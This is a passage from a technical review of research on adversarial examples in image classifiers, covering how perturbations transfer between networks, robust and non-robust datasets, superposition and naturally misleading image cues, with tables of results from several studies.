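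Suppose the copies give clean frogs a 98% probability of frog and 2% of horse, and the reverse for clean horses. The score reaches 0.10 when an attack lowers the frog probability to about 94%, 0.16 at 90%, and 0.46 at 60%, even though the copies still label the image a frog at 60%.

A threshold of 0.10 therefore counts an example as a bug only if the copies hardly react. An example above the threshold does not necessarily transfer in the sense of changing another network's label. Without the square root, the score of 0.16 would be 0.03, which is below the threshold. Crawford and colleagues call their measure a distance, which implies the root, but their formula doesn't show it.

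They also checked whether examples that transfer behave more like natural images. They made targeted examples with a limit of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Of the ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% kept the target label and 4.5% returned to the true one. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, 3.9% kept the target label and 85.7% returned to the true one.

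If slight changes to an image are enough to defeat a bug, a defence can restore the true label merely by disturbing the image. Its success in a test would then be weak evidence about the pixels it kept.

### How common bugs are

The table shows results for targeted PGD on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them.

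| Training | Limit on δ | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
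| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For a standard network, most successful attacks at 1/255 are bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 are. These proportions count only successful attacks, which are much rarer at 1/255. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from about a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then nearly disappear by 8/255.

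Even then, only PGD stops finding bugs. Nakkiran's attack produced them for almost every image at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation is often enough to create a bug but not to change a feature of the data, and that gradient attacks tend to change features instead once the perturbation limit is large enough.

If Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resembled the one in this experiment, nearly all of their PGD perturbations, which had the same limit of 8/255, would also have affected retrained copies. Those perturbations as a whole would then contain a shared signal that harms other networks, but we don't know how much of it lies on the trivial pixels. This may not hold for other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, 10.3% of successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.10 at 8/255.

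Adversarial training appears to reduce the share of successful attacks that are bugs. The share is 36.6% for the adversarially trained network at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 64.3% for the standard network at 1/255, where accuracy under attack is similar. The standard network's share at 8/255 is only 0.2%, but comparing the two networks at the same limit is less fair because that limit is a much weaker attack on the adversarially trained one.

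SAM makes a network harder to attack by reducing bugs, but it doesn't make the learned features more robust. Crawford and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool a network, using only the gradients of retrained copies of that network. The average L-infinity size was 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. SAM probably helps because bugs tend to lie in narrow dips of the loss, where a small random change to the image is enough to undo the error.

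### Limits of the metric

The metric assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly if performance varies a lot between training runs. A real feature that only one network in five had learned would look like a bug.

The opposite error is also possible. All the copies are ResNet50s, so a weakness of that architecture would affect every copy and count as a feature of the data, even though the 2018 split by source found that architecture contributes a distinct part. Adding other architectures to the ensemble would help separate architectural weaknesses from features of the data.

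The signal might transfer only between networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks with different learning objectives. The comparison covered supervised learning, contrastive learning (which matches different views of an image), masked-image modelling (which fills in hidden patches) and diffusion models.

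Crawford and colleagues also think that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum. Even examples designed to be bugs may retain some features of the target class. A score of 0.3 could mean that the perturbation contains a moderate amount of shared signal, or a little shared signal and a large quirk. The metric gives one number for the whole example and does not show which pixels are responsible.

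### Applying the metric to each part

It would be simple to use the metric on the parts of a perturbation. The experimenter would attack one network, split δ with the mask, and calculate the scores of x + M_s·δ and x + M_t·δ as well as x + δ. The trivial part usually doesn't change the label, so the calculation would have to take the second class in step 5 from the full attack. It would also have to include the images on which a part fails to fool the attacked network. If the full perturbation has a high score, four results are possible:

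| Salient part | Trivial part | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0 | The shared signal is mainly on the salient pixels, and the trivial part is harmless to the copies as well |
| Near 0 | High | The salient part exploits a quirk, and the trivial part carries the signal that affects other networks |
| High | High | Both parts carry the shared signal, and both disturb other networks |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The two parts affect the copies only when they act together |

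The second result would best fit Fu and colleagues' description, because the salient part would be specific to one model and the trivial part would generalize across models. But if the trivial part moved the copies towards the target class, the effect that generalized would be harmful.

The score has no sign, so it can't distinguish harm from help. If the copies gave a blurry frog a 60% probability of being a frog, and the trivial part raised this to 98%, the score would be 0.46, as in the earlier example. The experimenter would also have to record the copies' probabilities for the true class and the target class. A consistent rise for the true class would be evidence of a protective component.

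A score near 0 would not rule out a weak signal that a new network could still learn. A more sensitive test would average the change in the copies' logits for the target class over thousands of images, using random noise as a baseline.

A linear model suggests that saliency would separate strong pixels from weak ones without separating a network's quirks from features of the data. Suppose each pixel's weight is the sum of a part shared by all copies and a part specific to one copy, and that the two parts are independent and follow bell curves. FGSM's effect on another copy is then, on average, a fraction of its effect on the attacked network, and that fraction is the same for every pixel. In the bell-curve classifier, the trivial part accounts for 51% of the full effect on the attacked network, so it would also account for 51% of the effect on the copies.

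### Features that people can recognise

The shared signal in a perturbation is sometimes visible. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) reasoned that perturbations made against different networks contain different noise, so averaging them should leave what they share. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one on 270 networks. For each network they used ten copies of the photograph with slight random noise added, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

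Menn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks produced an effect they call masking. The averaged perturbation looks like a negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph weakens the features that identify the true class. They inverted the averaged perturbations and asked volunteers to choose the class of each from the 20 options. For the BIM attack, the volunteers were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those made against a single network.

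The resemblance does not seem to be an artefact. Attacks normally clip the adversarial image to the valid range of pixel values, which can imprint the photograph on the perturbation, so Menn and colleagues left this step out. They also repeated the averaging without the random noise and could still see the features, though less clearly.

This is good evidence that untargeted perturbations contain information about the true class, and that this information generalizes across networks. But the information describes what the attack removes from the image, and adding the perturbations lowers accuracy. Menn and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.02, about 5/255, in the direction given by the perturbation. BIM perturbations from a single network lowered the average accuracy of three other networks from about 81% to 63.3%. The averaged perturbations lowered the accuracy of four test networks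 from 81.8% to 13.2%. Random changes of the same size left it at 82.0%.

Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the target class instead, such as a larger, redder crest on a hen perturbed to be classified as a cock. This effect was subtler and appeared mainly between similar classes. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues think recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from perturbations, but this explanation seems less convincing for random targets, because most of them look nothing like the source image.

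Adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on object-level features, which may make attacks on them transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on these networks fool a wide range of other networks, whereas those made on standard networks depend on narrower cues. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also found better transfer from robust networks to standard ones, but the benefit shrank as ε increased further. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), PGD examples transferred well between robust networks but weakly in other pairings. The advantage therefore probably depends on the target network and on how robust the source network is.

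Menn and colleagues' experiments also link generalization across networks with generalization across attacks. They compared perturbations from BIM, CW and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest step across a class boundary. For a single network, the cosine similarity between different attacks' perturbations was 0.13 to 0.31, where 1 means the same direction. When the perturbations were averaged over networks and noisy copies, the similarity rose to between 0.43 and 0.64. Averaging thus makes what the attacks share clearer by canceling out features specific to individual networks.

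This is in tension with the idea that the trivial part is what attacks have in common. Menn and colleagues measured the similarity only within the outline of the object, where the salient pixels tend to lie. Their measurement shows that attacks share a good deal in the region where Fu and colleagues expect attack-specific damage, but not whether the background is equally similar.

Menn and colleagues also separately added the object and background parts of the averaged perturbations to clean photographs. This is the closest existing experiment to a transfer test of the salient and trivial parts, although an outline is only a rough substitute for a saliency mask. The object part lowered the four networks' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though it covered slightly more of the image. In the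 version without random noise, making the changes five times as large lowered accuracy to as little as 11.3% with the object part, while accuracy with the background part levelled off at 61.4% to 66.9%. The background part still did more damage than random noise over the whole image.

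## Testing whether the learned signal is robust

A network can learn a target class from perturbations, and the same perturbations often affect other networks, but neither finding shows that the learned signal would survive an attack. To test this, the experimenter must also attack the network trained on the perturbations, by adversarially perturbing clean test images, and count how many it still labels correctly.

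Mouton and colleagues ran this test on their five sets of medical images. The networks trained on perturbations alone had done better than chance on every clean test set. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, the same limit as for the training perturbations, their accuracy was at most 0.04%. Networks trained on the original images did no better, while adversarially trained networks were between 57% and 74% accurate.

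The signal was also fragile under common image corruptions such as blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. On four of the five datasets, the accuracy of the networks trained on perturbations fell to just above chance. Adversarial training helped again. On corrupted PathMNIST images, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%, although the ordinary one scored about 12 points higher on intact images.

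The failure under attack is unsurprising, because a small perturbation can contain only a little of any robust feature. The two linear features from the earlier definitions each have a usefulness of 0.5. An attacker limited to 8/255 can change the robust one by 0.16 and the brittle one by 1.25. The attack can therefore reverse the brittle feature but add only about a third of the robust feature's usual strength. For linear features, this limit follows from the definition, because a feature that an attacker could change by more than its average strength would not be robust.

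δ can contain robust evidence for the target class, as Goh's work on leakage suggests, but less of it than a typical clean image of that class. A new network could still learn a robust feature from this weaker evidence. The same feature appears at full strength in clean images, where a small attack could not reverse it. Perturbation learning could therefore produce a robust network in principle, but the brittle features are much stronger in the training images, and the network presumably learns those.

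Ilyas and colleagues also made perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. New networks trained on the perturbed images, labeled with the target classes, did poorly on clean test images, and their accuracy on those images fell during training. The perturbations were mostly too small to change the robust network's prediction, so they contained little evidence for the target class.

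### Building a dataset from robust features

Models could also fail under attack because of ordinary training, which doesn't favor robust features when brittle ones also predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built a CIFAR-10 training set in which, as far as possible, only robust features predict the label.

1. Train a network adversarially. Let g(x) be its internal representation of image x, which is the list of activations just before the output layer.
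2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x′ at random.
3. Starting from x′, change the pixels in 1,000 gradient steps to make ‖g(z) − g(x)‖ as small as possible, where z is the changed image.
4. Store z with the label y.

The output layer receives only the representation, so z gives the robust network nearly the same evidence as x. Everything else in z should come from x′, which is unrelated to y, assuming the optimisation doesn't change features outside g.

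Repeating the procedure with an ordinarily trained network gives the non-robust dataset. Its images still look like x′, so people would think the labels were wrong. In the robust dataset, z visibly takes on the content of x, so the images are not clean images with a small δ added. Training a network on them tests whether an experimenter can isolate the robust features of the data, not whether a perturbation contains any.

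The table combines the original results with those of Crawford and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2026. Only the second row uses adversarial training.

| Training | Clean, 2019 | L2 size 0.25 | L2 size 0.5 | Clean, 2026 | L-infinity size 3/255 | L-infinity size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
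| Non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

At 8/255, the adversarially trained network keeps 61.6% accuracy, while the one trained on the robust dataset keeps 2.0%, no more than the one trained on the non-robust dataset. This is consistent with the 2019 results because the attacks differ in size. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the largest limit in the original experiment. A change of 3/255 gives 0.65, and at that limit the robust dataset still makes a large difference. But adversarial training shows that a network can learn CIFAR-10 features that withstand 8/255, and the network trained on the robust dataset does not learn them, a shortfall researchers call the robustness gap.

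Ilyas and colleagues found that the constructed images account for part of the gap. Under attacks with an L2 size of 0.25, the network trained on the robust dataset was 77.33% accurate on its own training images, 62.49% on new images constructed the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop comes from failing to generalize to new constructed images, and the rest from the difference between constructed and natural images.

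Some of the remaining robustness may not be real. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used AutoAttack to test networks trained on a version of the robust dataset. With perturbations limited to 4/255, a simple convolutional network had 0.02% accuracy and AlexNet had 0.98%. Accuracy stayed high under the part of AutoAttack that follows the cross-entropy gradient but collapsed under the other parts. They concluded that the networks were so confident that this gradient vanished.

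Training details account for some of this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues found that randomly flipping and cropping the images during training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 4.27% to 12.37%. With an L2 limit of 0.5, it rose from 8.24% to 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. The robust dataset therefore seems to confer some robustness, but only against small perturbations.

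Other ways of constructing a dataset may produce more robust networks. In *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022), networks trained normally on a version of CIFAR-10 optimised for robustness kept 54.74% and 26.79% accuracy in two attack settings, compared with 6.28% and 0.02% for networks trained on natural images. Networks trained on adversarial examples made against a robust classifier kept only 10.51% and 0.21%.

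### Two explanations of the robustness gap

Li, Wang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that adversarial vulnerability does not come from the data alone. In their view, a network trained only on robust features still has weaknesses of its own, and removing them requires changing how the network is trained.

Crawford and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their Jensen–Shannon metric. If the remaining weaknesses were adversarial bugs, successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset should have little effect on retrained copies. At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, the threshold for a bug. The other 90% changed something that the copies also relied on. They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged during training, even though the dataset was meant to exclude them.

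They also used the network trained on the robust dataset to build a second dataset by the same matching procedure. The new images still looked like the random starting images, as in the non-robust dataset. This suggests that the network had not learned robust features, which should have made the images visibly resemble their labelled class. The evidence is weaker than the metric because it relies on judging sample images by eye.

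Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. The overall shape of a dog, for instance, comes with small patches of texture that also predict "dog". Because both predict the label equally well, a network trained in the ordinary way can learn the patches and neglect the shape. The dataset therefore doesn't determine which of its patterns the network will use.

This seems to be the better explanation of the gap at 8/255, though it is less complete for weaker attacks. At 3/255, the network trained on the robust dataset is 41 points below the adversarially trained one, and 40.3% of successful attacks on the former counted as bugs. The copies also trained on the same constructed images, so if 1,000 gradient steps left faint traces that predict the label, all the copies could have learned them, and the metric would count them as features of the data.

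If a network trained on the trivial part alone resisted attacks, that would be strong evidence that δ has a robust part. Failure to resist them would be weaker evidence against one, because ordinary training can produce a fragile classifier even from robust features.

### Signals that only classifiers learn

Li, Wang and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are features at all. If someone stamps an arbitrary pattern on every training image of a class, a classifier will learn to use it, even though the pattern has nothing to do with the class. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with several kinds of learning, not only training on labels.

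They compared ordinary supervised training with the three self-supervised methods mentioned earlier (contrastive learning, masked-image modelling and diffusion), which learn from images without labels. After training each network on the robust or non-robust dataset, they fitted a linear classifier to its representation. They divided the classifier's accuracy by that of a network trained on natural images with the same method, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the measure of usefulness.

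On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust dataset had a ratio of 0.645 for supervised learning but only 0.074 for contrastive learning. (The published minimum for that row is 0.134, which cannot be right if one of the four ratios is 0.074.)

The pattern was similar for non-robust features extracted from self-supervised networks. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.71% with supervised training and 10.09% with masked-image modelling. Guessing would give 10%.

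But the poor results for self-supervised learning may have another explanation. In the non-robust dataset, the part of each image related to its label is a small perturbation added to an unrelated photograph. Supervised training pushes a network to use the perturbation because nothing else predicts the label. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so it favors representing the photograph instead. The low ratios may therefore show that the signal is faint, not that it is an arbitrary pattern like the stamp.

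The evidence from transfer is also not clear-cut, because part of the barrier between learning methods comes from how the experimenters constructed the attacks. An attack built on the contrastive loss lowered a network's classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But a simpler contrastive attack that only pushed the image's representation away from the original lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

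If Li, Wang and colleagues are right, a network can learn from δ only because δ exploits a shortcut specific to classification. The signal could still generalize between the classifiers in most of these experiments, but it would not be a robust component. They also found that networks trained on the robust dataset had little robustness across learning methods. With a linear classifier on top of each network, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.52% after supervised training and 0.23% after contrastive learning.

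### Patterns shared with robust features

The best evidence that perturbations are related to robust features comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, in which Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish two kinds of non-robust feature. One kind responds to statistical artefacts in the dataset that have no connection with what people see. The other, which they call entangled with robust features, responds to a small piece of a recognisable pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

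They tested a network that should have learned only non-robust features on images in which only robust features should be useful. They trained the network by perturbation learning with random target labels. They made the images by applying the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to the test set, using adversarially trained networks of different strengths. If non-robust features had nothing to do with robust ones, the network should do no better than chance on these images.

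To guard against leakage, they also trained a control network whose targets were a fixed function of the true class, such as a shifted label. Without entanglement, the control should score below chance.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Matched to a network trained with ε = 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
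| Matched to a network trained with ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Matched to a network trained with ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Matched to a network trained with ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

The limits are L2 norms, and chance is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet. Every result is above chance, including the control's. On CIFAR-10, the control beats chance by only 1 to 4 points. Sampling error with 10,000 test images is about 0.3 points, so this margin is probably not due to the particular test images, though a different training run might change it. On ImageNet-9, the control scores about twice chance, which is much more convincing.

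Networks can learn something from perturbations that also helps them recognise images rebuilt from robust features. A perturbation towards "dog" may strengthen a texture that real dogs have, without making a dog visible to a person. In that sense, δ changes patterns found in robust features.

A feature can respond to part of a robust pattern even if an attacker can easily reverse its response. For example, a detector for the texture of a dog's nose helps a network recognize dogs, but an attacker can fool it by slightly changing a few pixels. Springer and colleagues classify the entangled features as non-robust from the start, and their experiment does not attack the networks that learned them.

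On the CIFAR-10 test images matched with ε = 1/2, an ordinary network scored 69.2%, while the one trained on perturbations scored 23.4%. Most of what makes the rebuilt images recognisable therefore did not help the network trained on perturbations.

There is also some doubt about the test images, because the matching procedure gives the rebuilt image the evidence that a robust network uses but might also add unrelated brittle patterns. This objection applies most to the results for ε = 1/16, since a network trained with that limit is only slightly robust. The training images contained whole perturbations, so the experiment does not show whether the shared patterns lie on salient or trivial pixels. A natural guess is the salient ones, because features such as a dog's nose are part of the object.

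### Interference between features

Researchers who study superposition propose that adversarial perturbations exploit the overlap between features that arises when a layer has too few dimensions for them. Stevinson and colleagues also use this overlap to explain transfer. Suppose the direction for "horse" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 50 unrelated features. If an attacker raises each of those features by 0.05, the apparent evidence for "horse" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, even though the attacker has added nothing that looks like a horse.

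On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the network can suppress a little interference between them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks succeed by adding up many small amounts of interference. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

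For real networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody can change superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a small number of learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that features overlap less in the adversarially trained networks. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

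Stevinson and colleagues made a more exact prediction in an artificial classification task. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the one PGD produced. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random perturbations. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so there may be other causes.

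Under superposition, δ is unlikely to have a protective part, because every change in the best attack on the linear network pushes towards the target class. Inputs with weak interference would be like the six trivial pixels in the eight-pixel classifier, which look harmless alone but still contribute to the error.

Gorton and Lewis's account is compatible with networks learning from perturbations. They suggest that attacks combine interfering pieces of useful computations, so a new network trained on the attacks learns a real signal. If this learning depends on the two networks having similar overlaps, as the transfer of attacks does, the signal generalizes because the networks share a weakness, which is nearly the opposite of generalizable robustness.

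*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with robust features. In the same kind of small network, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training discarded exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them.

The set-up makes this result very likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, so dropping a weak one adds about 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. The attack can change the input by up to 10% of its average size, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature. Elimadi acknowledges that such a network is far simpler than an image classifier. If the result carries over to image classifiers, adversarial training makes a network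 stop representing brittle patterns rather than find a robust part within them.

### Misleading cues in clean images

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs, whereas the experiments so far treat these features as useful until an attacker reverses them. The team looked for ImageNet validation images that an adversarially trained network labels correctly and an ordinary network gets wrong. These jammed images made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the total in their main comparison, which covered three architectures and two kinds of adversarial training, and 3.1% to 5.3% across all 17 robust networks they tried.

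An ordinary ResNet-50 had 2,140 jammed images. Removing their high frequencies restored the right label for 31.8%, so fine detail seems to have caused many of the errors. To test whether the detail was misleading in itself, Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of jammed images with the low frequencies of other images that both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combined images received the jammed image's wrong label. With 1,000 classes, two unrelated labels would match about 0.1% of the time by chance, so the high frequencies transferred almost none of the errors.

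The misleading effect also depends on the network and on the exact position of the image. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of different architectures, usually less than 15% of the images jammed for either one were jammed for both. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing the image removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones.

Some of this may just be disagreement between two imperfect networks. The ordinary network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so any change to those images can only raise its accuracy. Images near the boundary between two classes would also move in and out of the jammed set after a slight crop. Replacing the robust network with a second ordinary one would show how many images count as jammed for these reasons.

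The cues in this study are natural image content, not parts of δ, so the results bear on Fu and colleagues' claim only by analogy. They suggest that the effect of a fine pattern may depend on the image around it. If the same is true of the trivial part of δ, testing it on the image it was made for would not show what it does on other images. The analogy is limited because the networks that Kumano and colleagues trained on perturbed noise learned from perturbations separated from any photograph.

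Jammed images have no perturbation, so they also show that removing content can correct an error without help from the remains of one. But the filter that corrected about 680 jammed images made the ordinary network misclassify about 4,900 (14.9%) of the 33,071 images that both networks had labelled correctly.
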